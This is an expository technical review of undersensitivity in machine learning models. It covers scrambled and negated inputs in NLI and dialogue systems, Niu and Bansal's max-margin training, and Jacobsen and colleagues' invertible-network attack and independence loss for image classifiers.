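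Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence. One passage says that Phillips managed the Apollo programme, and a classifier judged with 0.99 confidence that this passage answered the swapped question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" This is a clear case of undersensitivity, because the question makes sense and the passage doesn't answer it. Across the five tasks, 86% to 98% of predictions stayed the same after such swaps. These percentages aren't error rates, because swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes whether it is favourable, and nobody checked how many true labels had changed.

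Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 scrambled versions of each MNLI sentence pair, moving every word from its original place. When the model RoBERTa had classified the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions on average. The share was 66% even among versions in which hardly any neighbouring words had stayed together. Older kinds of network and models for Chinese behaved similarly. The paper is often quoted for another figure, that RoBERTa gave the original's correct label to at least one scrambled version for 98.7% of the pairs. That figure means little by itself, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries.

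### What should a model do with nonsense?

If a scrambled sentence or a fragment like "did" has no correct answer, no prediction for it can be wrong. An unchanged prediction then does not count as undersensitivity, because the condition o(x′) ≠ o(x) requires the judge to have an answer for the altered input. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) define their edits as changes that leave an input with no correct label. They sorted words alphabetically, reversed them, repeated some and dropped others. Crowdworkers marked between 80% and 100% of the results as meaningless, depending on the edit, compared with 8% of untouched sentences.

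Researchers disagree about what a model should do instead. Gupta and colleagues expect a reliable model to pick a label at random, with low confidence. Sinha and colleagues consider having the model always answer "neutral" or give each label the same probability. Pham and colleagues want the model to reject the input if one of the labels allows it. RoBERTa did none of these when Gupta and colleagues sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses alphabetically. It kept 79% of its predictions, with an average confidence of about 95%.

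Keeping the prediction can still be a good guess, because someone who types words in the wrong order usually had a normal sentence in mind, and a useful program would try to recover it. People can sometimes do this too. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 scrambled pairs. One expert recovered the original label for 58% of them and the other for 38%, while guessing would yield about 33%. RoBERTa had labeled all 200 correctly, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen pairs it got right. The high confidence is harder to defend, because the same words can often form sentences with different meanings.

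Another remedy is to let the model reject an input. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" class and trained RoBERTa on damaged examples. It then recognised 97% of the damaged MNLI inputs, but its accuracy on normal ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Making its probabilities match its accuracy more closely had almost no effect on how often it kept its predictions. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports similar success with an extra class for scrambled text.

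Such a class does not necessarily fix undersensitivity. A classifier may learn to detect scrambled sentences and still treat "Apollo managed Phillips" like "Phillips managed Apollo". Conversely, it may rely on individual words when a sentence is scrambled but use their order when the sentence is intact. To test whether a model is sensitive to changes in meaning, researchers need altered inputs that still make sense, like the well-formed questions in the 2020 reading-comprehension work.

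### Language models and missing text

A model that writes free text can respond that a question is incomplete, so the lack of a suitable label no longer explains why it answers anyway. It can also fill in the missing words. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first part of mathematics problems and let them continue the text. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", one model reproduced the rest of the problem, which is to count the values of n for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

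Given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. On problems newer than the model, the figures were 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had seen the older problems in training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the later Qwen3 models also did well on truncated older problems but badly on truncated ones from a 2025 competition.

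Some endings are easy to guess without having seen the problem before. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested seven models on 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than every model. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed 8.6% exactly, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. They never did so when given 60% or less, so Wu and colleagues' main result holds up. The language model's answer stayed the same because it could supply the deleted words from memory, not because it neglected them as the 2018 classifiers did.

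Recent language models can still extract much of the information in scrambled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a competition problem from a written-out chain of reasoning. They were right in 62% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, when the chain's words were shuffled, but in no more than 2.7% when the words were replaced with random ones. This is not undersensitivity, since the problem's correct answer had not changed. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models had to restore scrambled set expressions, which have only one accepted order. They often explained an expression's meaning correctly but failed to reorder its parts, which people can often do.

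## Dialogue models and max-margin training, 2018

Deleting or shuffling words often leaves text with no correct answer. In September 2018, Niu and Bansal tested dialogue systems with edits that usually leave readable text, such as adding "not" to a sentence. They called these "Should-Change" edits because the new meaning calls for a different reply. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases and grammar mistakes, tested for oversensitivity. They then trained the systems to react to the Should-Change edits, using a penalty that compares how probable the same reply is under two inputs.

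### Adding "not" to support chats

The main task was technical support, using the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a large collection of online chats in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. A dialogue model reads a chat up to some point and writes the next message.

Niu and Bansal scored replies with two F1 measures that Serban, Klinger and colleagues had introduced in *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), because two replies can mean the same thing in different words and checking for an identical prediction would not work. Activity F1 measures how far the technical verbs in the model's reply, such as "install", overlap with those in the human reply from the original chat. Entity F1 does the same for technical nouns, such as the names of programs. A script finds these words using lists of 192 verbs and about 3,300 nouns and commands.

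They tested two models, VHRED and Reranking-RL. VHRED summarises each message as a list of numbers, combines these into a summary of the chat, and writes a reply word by word. Reranking-RL learns partly by reinforcement, adjusting itself to increase a numerical reward. The reward is lower when its reply would also be probable after a random, unrelated chat, which discourages stock replies.

The first Should-Change edit, Add Negation, negates the first verb of each message. For example, "Suggest you reinstall grub" becomes "suggest you don't reinstall grub" (GRUB starts the operating system). The second, Antonym, replaces the first verb, adjective or adverb that has an opposite. Researchers later used the same idea to test classifiers of sentence pairs. If a model reacts properly to these edits, its replies should move away from the recorded ones and F1 should fall, so a stable score is a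 bad result. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the unedited chats.

| Edit | VHRED, activity | VHRED, entity | Reranking-RL, activity | Reranking-RL, entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | 5.67 | 3.73 |
| Negation added | 6.06 | 3.42 | 5.61 | 3.79 |
| Antonym | 5.85 | 3.56 | 5.68 | 3.70 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10* | 3.42 | 5.49* | 3.56* |
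| Common words dropped | 5.49* | 3.44 | 5.51* | 4.09* |
| Words paraphrased | 5.38* | 3.18* | 5.28* | 3.07* |
| Whole messages paraphrased | 4.25* | 2.48* | 4.47* | 2.63* |
| Grammar errors | 5.60* | 3.09* | 5.33* | 3.25* |

Neither negation nor antonyms changed any score significantly. The statistical test could detect small differences, since VHRED's rise from 5.94 to 6.10 was significant. Paraphrasing whole messages, which should have made no difference, lowered activity F1 by more than a point in both models.

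Part of that contrast comes from the size of the edits, since a paraphrase may replace most of a message while a negation adds a word or two. The paraphrases also came from a neural network, and people rated them only 3.26 out of 5. One paraphrase turned the question "any idea on options to fix?" into a statement that the other person didn't know about options to fix.

Reranking-RL's training already discouraged replies that would suit any chat, but that was apparently not enough to make the model react to a "not". A reply can be specific to a conversation about GRUB and still not depend on whether the other person recommended reinstalling it.

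### Similar scores, different replies

All these scores range from 0 to 100, so an activity F1 of 6 is very low. Most replies probably share no technical verb with the recorded one. Niu and Bansal explained in *Automatically Learning Data Augmentation Policies for Dialogue Tasks* (2019) that a support chat can have many valid continuations, each with different verbs and nouns. A low score is therefore understandable, but it also means that one reply can replace another without changing the average.

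The replies did change. As a second measure, Niu and Bansal averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words of each reply, then computed the cosine similarity between the averages before and after an edit. Identical replies score 1.

| Edit | VHRED | Reranking-RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation added | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Antonym | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 0.71 | 0.86 |
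| Words paraphrased | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Grammar errors | 0.58 | 0.74 |

VHRED's replies changed about as much after a negation as after a swap of neighbouring words, and less than after grammar errors. The models therefore did not ignore the edits altogether, but they seem to have reacted to a reversal of meaning much as they reacted to noise.

Niu and Bansal also measured the similarity between the original and altered inputs by comparing their average word vectors. The similarity was 0.96 to 0.98 for negation and antonyms, which they interpret as a sign that the chat's meaning had hardly changed to the model. But changing one word barely moves the average of many word vectors, whatever the model does with that word. Swapping neighbouring words necessarily gave a similarity of 1.00, because an average doesn't depend on order.

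The F1 scores are also a weak test of negation because the script that extracts activities keeps the listed verbs but discards "not". If a model correctly changed its response from "install it" to "don't install it", its activity F1 would stay the same.

A higher F1 does not reliably mean a better reply either. In experiments by Serban and colleagues, one model scored 11.43 on activity F1 and another 4.34, but people rated their relevance almost equally, at 1.04 and 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 4. Serban and colleagues suspect that the raters noticed software names more readily than actions, even though the actions matter more for solving the problem.

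### Whether the right reply changed

Niu and Bansal had people rate the paraphrases but not the negated messages or the antonyms, so nobody checked how often the Should-Change edits changed which replies were appropriate. This would be harder to check than in reading comprehension because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes, a dialogue has no single appropriate response. A reply that suits the original chat may also suit the edited one.

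In one published example of the problem, the Antonym edit changed "depends on the fs of the sd card" to "depends off the fs of the sd card" ("fs" is short for file system). Reranking-RL gave the same reply to both, suggesting a USB drive. A person would probably have read "off" as a typo and also given both the same reply.

In another chat, the last message is a command to list a file's details. Reranking-RL replied with a line of file details both before and after negations were added to the earlier messages. That reply still answers the command, although according to the edited chat the file wasn't there.

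The GRUB example is closer to undersensitivity. VHRED gave the same reply to both versions, about having a Windows XP partition and wanting to install Ubuntu on it. The reply doesn't address the advice in either version, so the example fails the stricter definition, which requires the original answer to be right. Because the models' F1 scores are so low, few of their replies are likely to meet that requirement.

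A better test would have people write or approve a reply for each edited dialogue. Niu and Bansal released their code and their negated and antonym test sets, so others could run this test.

### The max-margin loss

For the Should-Not-Change edits, Niu and Bansal used ordinary adversarial training. They paired each edited chat with the recorded reply and trained the model to make that reply more probable. This teaches the model to respond the same way despite a typo or a paraphrase.

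The same method would not work for negation. If "suggest you don't reinstall grub" were paired in training with the reply to "suggest you reinstall grub", the model would learn to ignore the "don't". The model could not train on correct replies to the negated chats either, because no one had written any. Niu and Bansal could assume only that the recorded reply should be less probable after the edited chat than after the original.

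A max-margin loss expresses this assumption. Let s be the original chat, a the edited chat and t the recorded reply. With the signs corrected, the total to be minimised is

L = −Σ log P(t | s) + α Σ max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

where the sums run over the training examples. The first term is the usual one, which rewards a high probability for the recorded reply. The second is a penalty that applies until the reply's log-probability is higher under the original chat than under the edited one by at least the margin M. Niu and Bansal set M to 0.1 and the weight α to 1.

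Suppose that log P(t | s) is −20.00 and log P(t | a) is −20.03. The reply is only e^0.03 ≈ 1.03 times as probable after the original chat as after the edited one, so the edit had almost no effect. The penalty is max(0, 0.1 − 20.03 + 20.00) = 0.07, and the total loss for this example is 20.00 + 0.07 = 20.07. If training lowers log P(t | a) to −20.10 while the other value stays the same, the penalty falls to zero.

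The margin of 0.1 in log-probability is small. It requires the reply to be about 10.5% more probable under the original chat than under the altered one (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105). Spread evenly over a ten-word reply, that is about 1% per word. Both models choose the most probable word at each step, and a 1% shift will rarely change that choice. A model can therefore satisfy the margin and still give the same reply to both chats.

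Niu and Bansal's printed formula has no minus sign before the first term, so minimising it would make the recorded replies less probable. In the example, the printed total is −20.00 + 0.07 = −19.93. If both log-probabilities dropped by 10, the total would improve to −29.93, even though the reply would be about 22,000 times less probable. The models' scores on normal chats did not collapse after training, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

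Both image-description papers that inspired the loss include the minus sign. In *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (2015), the task is to describe one object in a photograph so that a listener can pick it out. The penalty applies when a description is nearly as probable for another object in the same picture as for the target, so the model learns to mention that a girl is wearing pink if the other girl in the picture is not. *A Joint Speaker-Listener-Reinforcer Model for Referring Expressions* (2016) adds a second penalty, which applies when a description of another object is nearly as probable for the target as the target's own description.

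Both papers compare two real objects, using descriptions that people wrote to distinguish the target from the others. In the dialogue version, an automatic edit produces the negative example. Whenever the edit leaves the right reply unchanged, as "depends off" does, the penalty trains the model to react to a difference it should ignore.

Niu and Bansal report in an appendix that the printed loss also failed on models that had already finished ordinary training. These models already gave the recorded reply a higher probability under the original chat than under the edited one, so the penalty had nothing to correct. Training from scratch would have avoided this, but it took several days for each type of edit. They therefore replaced the recorded reply, t, in the penalty with the model's current reply. Because these replies change during training, they provide new examples to learn from.

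If the trained models already gave the recorded reply a higher probability after the unedited chat than after the edited one, then the edits did affect their probabilities, at least on chats from the training data. The models may have detected the negations more often than the F1 scores suggest, but without a large enough shift in probability to change the replies they generated.

### Effects of the training

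After max-margin training, activity F1 on the edited chats fell in every case, as intended. The table compares the scores before and after training.

| Model and edit | Edited chats, before | Edited chats, after | Normal chats, before | Normal chats, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VHRED, negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 5.94 | 6.07 |
| VHRED, antonym | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.94 | 5.98 |
| Reranking-RL, negation | 5.61 | 4.92 | 5.67 | 6.10 |
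| Reranking-RL, antonym | 5.68 | 5.30 | 5.67 | 5.80 |

Entity F1 on negated chats also fell, from 3.42 to 3.12 for VHRED and from 3.79 to 2.78 for Reranking-RL. The training evidently changed many replies more than the small margin required.

A lower score shows that the replies became less like the recorded ones, which can happen because they became appropriate or because they got worse. After training, VHRED answered the negated GRUB chat by saying twice in one sentence that it didn't know how to do that. This differs from its earlier reply, as intended, but makes little sense as a response to advice against reinstalling a program. Niu and Bansal did not ask people to judge the trained models' replies to edited chats.

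Human raters compared replies to 100 normal chats, with one rater per chat. VHRED trained on negation won 34 comparisons against the original VHRED, lost 41 and tied 25. Trained on antonyms, it won 40 and lost 31. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Consistent with this, VHRED's small gains in automatic scores on normal chats were not significant. Reranking-RL's gains in activity F1 were significant with both edits, but it had no human evaluation of this kind.

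Niu and Bansal tested whether the loss itself, rather than the negations or antonyms, had caused the improvement on normal chats. They repeated the training with random chats from the dataset in place of the edited ones and found no significant change in either model. The extra training steps alone are therefore unlikely to explain Reranking-RL's gains.

The control is weaker as a test of the loss. A reply about GRUB is usually far less probable after an unrelated chat about printers, so the margin would often be satisfied from the start and the penalty would be zero. Image results in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* also suggest this weakness. Training against any other object in the picture raised the accuracy of finding the described object from 65.4% to 67.7%, while training against objects of the same kind raised it to 69.9%. Training against similar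 alternatives helped more, and a random chat is a very dissimilar alternative.

Training against oversensitivity improved VHRED more on normal chats. Training on all five Should-Not-Change edits together raised its activity F1 to 6.74 and its entity F1 to 3.97, and raters preferred its replies by 49 to 28. Niu and Bansal call this the best result to date on the task, but their comparison omits two models from the paper that supplied their baseline scores, one with an activity F1 of 11.43 and another with an entity F1 of 6.31.

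### Random words between two bots

The second task, CoCoA, comes from *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017). Two players each have a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school and employer. Exactly one friend is on both lists, and the players must find that friend by chatting. On each turn, a player either sends a message, such as a question about who went to Columbia, or selects a friend as a guess. The other player sees the guess, and wrong guesses are allowed.

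Niu and Bansal had two copies of He and colleagues' model, DynoNet, play together. The edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models had no effect, so they tried much more drastic ones.

| Messages | Games completed | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.94 | 16.06 |
| Every word random | 0.82 | 22.87 |
| Random except for names and other listed details | 0.95 | 17.19 |
| Normal, but with misleading names and details | 0.77 | 24.11 |

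The bots completed 95% of games when every word except the entities (names, schools, employers and so on) was replaced, compared with 94% normally. Niu and Bansal conclude that the bots used only the entities in each other's messages.

DynoNet's design makes this plausible. It stores a player's list as a graph that links each friend to a school, an employer and other attributes. When a message mentions "Columbia", the model updates the entry for Columbia and passes the change along the links to friends who studied there. The update includes a summary of the whole message, so the model could also use the surrounding words, but the mention alone is enough to direct it to the right friends.

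A bot would be undersensitive if it treated "none of my friends work at Google" like "my friends work at Google". Completing a game with scrambled messages doesn't show undersensitivity, because the shared friend is the same person whatever the messages say. The paper is inconsistent about whether Niu and Bansal tested negation in this game. In one passage they seem to say that they applied all the successful Ubuntu edits to DynoNet, but in another they explain why they left out negation and antonyms.

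A high completion rate is also easy to reach. Even when every word was random, the bots completed 82% of games, because they could keep guessing and learn from each other's guesses. He et al. allowed up to 46 turns in games between bots, enough to guess through a list of 12. They had limited human players to one guess every ten seconds to discourage this kind of guessing. People completed fewer games than DynoNet (82% against 96%), often because someone left early, but had a higher success rate per guess (0.38 against 0.25).

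The number of turns is more informative. Removing everything except the entities added only about one turn per game, while removing the entities as well added almost seven. Misleading entities added eight and lowered completion below its level with random words, so the bots responded to entities. Niu and Bansal call the increase slight, but it lengthened the average game by half.

They did not use max-margin training on this task. With random words, the reply's probability is already close to zero under the edited input, so the penalty would almost never apply. With misleading names, the training would teach a bot to ignore any friend or school the other bot mentions that is also on its own list, which is the information it needs most. The loss is useful only when the model can detect from the input that the right reply has changed.

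### Later tests and methods

In their next dialogue paper, in 2019, Niu and Bansal used a program to search for the best combinations of harmless edits to train on, and did not pursue the Should-Change edits. This method raised VHRED's activity F1 from 5.94 to about 7.0.

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) measured changes in probability rather than overlap between replies. They altered chats in ten ways and recorded how much the perplexity of the original reply rose. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so it is higher when the reply is less expected. On a set of everyday conversations, shuffling the words in every message raised the perplexity of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, by only 0.15 from 28.73. The same change raised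 the perplexity of an older recurrent network with attention by 2.82 from 29.65.

In the chats about shared friends, deleting every noun raised the perplexity of the recurrent network with attention by 3.28, and deleting every verb raised it by 0.15. This fits the finding that names carry most of the useful information in this game. Like the other results on damaged text, it does not establish undersensitivity.

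*CoCo* (2020) comes closer to a direct test. It tests programs that keep a record of what a customer wants, such as a cheap restaurant in the city centre. The method changes the customer's goal and then generates a message to match, so the correct record is known in advance. People judged that more than 95% of the new conversations reflected the intended goal. The accuracy of three strong systems fell by up to 30.8%, though this figure counts all mistakes, not only those where a system kept the old record.

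The closest successor to the max-margin loss is the method of Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, which aims to stop dialogue models from giving dull replies that ignore the conversation. They argue that raising the probability of the recorded reply under the real chat and lowering it under an altered one trains the model badly, because the model represents the two chats almost identically and so is pushed in opposite directions on nearly the same input. This approach also treats a dull reply like a good one, although a dull reply should be improbable under both chats.

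Zhou and colleagues use a reward that grows the more an altered chat lowers a reply's probability, and a penalty that applies when the drop is smaller than a margin. The penalty is Niu and Bansal's expression with the sign reversed, but Zhou and colleagues multiply each correction by the size of the shortfall. A reply whose probability doesn't drop at all therefore gets a stronger correction than one that nearly meets the margin. In Niu and Bansal's loss, the correction has the same weight until the margin is reached.

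| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in perplexity from altered chats, everyday conversations | 2.71 | 3.69 |
| Rise in perplexity from altered chats, film subtitles | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Rise in perplexity from harmless rewording, everyday conversations | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Consistency with the chat, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | 3.05 |

The perplexity gains are uncertain because results on the everyday conversations varied between runs by more than the average gain. The human ratings are better evidence. In a separate comparison, removing the penalty lowered consistency from 3.02 to 2.82, so the margin seems to contribute. The tests with harmless rewordings showed that training the model to react to some edits did not make it react to all of them here. Niu and Bansal never tested whether their negation-trained models had become more sensitive to paraphrases.

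*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) also trains models to avoid certain replies, but it targets replies that are bad in themselves, such as malicious ones. A max-margin loss can penalise a good reply because it fits the wrong conversation equally well.

*Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) returned to negation in customer messages. It deals with models that turn a message into a list of numbers representing what the customer wants. Its remedy is to train them on groups of three messages, moving one message's numbers closer to those of a message with the same intent and further from those of a message with a different intent. As in the image work, the idea is to train on the alternatives that are easiest to confuse, so some of the contrasting messages are ones that the model had represented as similar although they asked for a different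 action or concerned a different object.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a result that resembles the Add Negation test but has a much clearer correct answer. The paper examines methods for changing a single fact stored in a language model. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". They also confidently answered "English" when the sentence ended in "is not". The paper attributes this to the editing methods, which can tie the new answer to a few words and bypass the rest of the sentence, so the failure doesn't show that the models mishandled negation before editing.

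## Image classifiers and the invertible-network attack, 2018 and 2019

In November 2018, two months after Niu and Bansal tested dialogue models with negations, Jacobsen and colleagues looked for undersensitivity in image classifiers. They built a classifier that can run backwards and used it to compute pictures that show one thing but receive exactly the same scores as a picture of something else. They needed this method because photographs have no equivalent of the word "not", so a simple edit rule could not reverse what an image shows. They blamed the usual training loss for the classifier's failure and proposed a replacement.

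### Same values, same scores or same class

A neural network works in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The logits come last. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish three conditions under which two images match as far as a network is concerned:

- A given layer computes the same values for both.
- Both have the same logits.
- Both get the same predicted class.

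The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it, so an image x belongs to one pre-image for each condition. Because the network computes the logits from the layer's values and the class from the logits, the set of images that share x's layer values lies within the set that shares its logits, which lies within the set that shares its class. The reverse doesn't hold, since different logits can give the same class. (One of the inclusion signs printed in the paper points the wrong way.)

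An invariance-based adversarial example is an image that has the same predicted class or the same logits as x but a different true label. If only the class has to match, such examples are easy to find. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that if the change can be of any size, an attacker who starts from an 8 can pick another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. Every ordinary mistake would then count as an invariance-based adversarial example. Matching the logits is much harder. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, all 1,000 scores have to match, including those for classes that neither image shows.

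### Two descriptions of one mistake

As with the helpdesk messages, whether a misclassified image counts as undersensitivity or oversensitivity depends on the starting image. An artificial task called "adversarial spheres" makes this precise. Each input is a point on one of two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. The true label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so anyone can calculate it without relying on human judgement.

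Suppose two spheres in 100 dimensions are centered at the origin and have radii 1 and 10. A good classifier uses all 100 coordinates to compute a point's distance from the origin, and labels the point "outer" if the distance is above 5.5. A faulty classifier leaves out the last coordinate. An attacker starts with the inner point (1, 0, …, 0) and changes the last coordinate to √99, or about 9.95. The distance is now √(1 + 99) = 10, so the point lies on the outer sphere, but the faulty classifier still computes a distance of 1 and labels it "inner".

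Tests on random points would almost never expose this fault. On the outer sphere, a typical coordinate is around 1, and leaving one out only reduces the measured distance from 10 to about 9.95. The classifier makes a mistake only if the last coordinate exceeds about 8.35, more than eight times its typical size. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can reach perfect accuracy on sampled data. They also cite earlier work in which trained networks learned to ignore up to 60% of the relevant coordinates and still scored almost perfectly.

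Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used a similar classifier to show why a single kind of test is not enough. The classifier ignored 10 of 500 coordinates, and the spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3. Ignoring coordinates can only shorten the measured distance, so the classifier may mistake an outer point for an inner one but never the reverse. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can reach these mistakes only by changing the true label, so a test for oversensitivity misses them. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified outer point can reach them only by keeping the true label, so a test for undersensitivity misses them.

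### A network that discards nothing

Nobody knows in advance which features of a photograph a trained network ignores. Most networks lose information as they process an image, for example by replacing every negative number with zero, and the lost information can't be recovered from the output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a fully invertible RevNet, a classifier that loses no information.

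The network's main building block splits a layer's numbers into two halves, u and v. It keeps u as it is and replaces v with v + g(u), where g can be any small network. Because u is unchanged, one can undo the step by computing g(u) again and subtracting it. The network applies many such steps, with the halves switching roles, and each can be undone in the same way. A photograph of about 150,000 numbers therefore produces about 150,000 output numbers, and running the steps in reverse restores the photograph exactly.

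The classifier uses 1,000 of these outputs as its logits, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ignores the remaining 149,000 or so. The paper calls the logits z_s, for "semantic", and the unused values z_n, for "nuisance". These names describe what each part should contain, but ordinary training does not keep information about the class out of z_n.

The invertible network was about as accurate as common networks of the time, so researchers could learn more about other classifiers from it than from a network that performed badly. Its top prediction was wrong for 29.50% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 28.70% for VGG19, 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for the larger ResNet-50. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its test error was 0.39%.

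### Swapping the unused values

The attack, called metameric sampling, needs two images, such as a cat and a ship:

1. Run the network on the cat and keep its logits.
2. Run the network on the ship and keep its unused values.
3. Put the cat's logits together with the ship's unused values and run the network backwards.

Running the network forwards on the resulting image returns the numbers used in step 3, so all 1,000 class probabilities exactly match those of the cat image. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. The new image is a metamer for the network because it has the same logits as the cat image, though it may look quite different to a person.

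If the logits held everything that makes a cat recognisable, the new image might be a cat with the ship photograph's lighting and background. It might also be noise, because there may be no real photograph with this combination of values.

On both MNIST and ImageNet, the new images looked like the images that supplied the unused values. In the example above, the result would be a picture of a ship that the network scores as a cat. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that almost any content can be combined with any set of logits. Their evidence is pictures, including a random batch from ImageNet in which a few had coloured blotches. They did not have people label the images, so there is no failure rate to compare with the results for paired photographs in visual question answering.

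A separate classifier trained on only the unused values of the MNIST network had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits. Both parts of the output therefore identify the digit almost perfectly, and on ordinary images they indicate the same digit. The attack makes them indicate different digits, so the network predicts the one indicated by the logits while the picture looks like the one indicated by the unused values.

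The true labels in the spheres task are certain. An invertible network trained on 500,000 random points classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Jacobsen and colleagues mapped its predictions on flat slices through the space. In slices through a point and its metamer, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A classifier trained on the unused values did not make this mistake in the same slices.

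The ship that is classified as a cat can also be described as an ordinary adversarial example, because it shows the same thing as the original photograph but gets a different prediction. The attack therefore adds an exact method for finding mistakes of a known kind, and evidence that the network had already computed the information needed to avoid them but left it out of the logits.

### The same attack on an ordinary network

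To check that the failure was not limited to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier. This network can't run backwards, so they changed an image's pixels over 3,000 steps to minimise the average squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of a target image. They set no limit on how much the image could change. The logits matched only approximately, whereas an invertible network produces an exact match in a single backward run. The resulting pictures again looked nothing like the target.

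Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) had already used almost the same attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They altered one photograph until its values at an inner layer resembled those of a second photograph, which they called the guide. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the alteration was practically invisible.

In tests on 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, never assigned the altered image its original class, and it assigned it the guide image's class 95% of the time. Other networks assigned the guide's class 97% to 100% of the time. In tests on more than 20,000 pairs, the altered image's internal values were also often closer to the guide's than any other image's were.

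The results depended on the network under attack. Other networks misclassified 54% of Sabour and colleagues' altered images on average, but usually did not choose the guide's class. If a ship image is altered to match a cat inside one network, another network may misclassify it as something other than a cat.

### Why ordinary training allows it

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the −log P(answer) from the visual question answering models, with the class in place of the answer. This loss depends only on the logits. Once they give the recorded class a probability close to 1 for every training image, the loss is close to zero and can barely be reduced further. If a few features are enough to reach this point, training does little to make the network use the others.

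Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common digits, complete knowledge of the label is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An invertible network keeps all the information in the image x, which allows two ways of dividing up the information about the label. One starts with the logits:

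I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The other starts with the unused values:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The bar means "given", so I(y; z_n | z_s) is the information about the label that the unused values add once the logits are known. Ordinary training increases I(y; z_s). When I(y; z_s) reaches the full 3.3 bits, the unused values add nothing on the training data, but they may still duplicate the information in the logits. The MNIST network was in this situation.

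The second equation suggests a remedy. If I(y; z_n) falls to zero, then I(y; z_s | z_n) must account for all the information about the label, so the unused values can no longer hold a second copy. To bring this about, the "independence cross-entropy" loss adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the label from the unused values:

min over the network, max over the second classifier: −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n).

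Here p is the probability that the main network assigns to the correct label, and q is the probability that the second classifier assigns to it. Training adjusts the second classifier to raise q, and the main network to raise p and lower q. If the unused values contain information about the digit, the second classifier learns to use it, which increases the main network's loss. Jacobsen and colleagues also added a term that encourages the logits and the unused values to be statistically independent.

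On MNIST, the new loss did not reduce accuracy:

| Test error when predicting the digit from | Ordinary loss | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| Unused values | 0.34% | 27.70% |

They then repeated the attack, keeping a digit's logits and gradually replacing its unused values with another digit's. After ordinary training, the attack could turn virtually any digit into any other, but after training with the new loss, it changed only the handwriting style. They tested the new loss only on digits, not on photographs.

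The new loss removed at most about half of the label information from the unused values, although Jacobsen and colleagues consider most of it removed. An error of 27.70% is high for MNIST, but the second classifier was still right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the unused values must then contain at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information.

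### What the theorem assumes

Jacobsen and colleagues also prove that the new loss protects against some changes to the data. The theorem compares the training images with a shifted set, such as images from which someone has removed a shortcut. It has three conditions:

- On the training data, the unused values contain no information about the label.
- The shift does not add any.
- On the shifted data, knowing the unused values does not make the logits more informative about the label, so that I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s).

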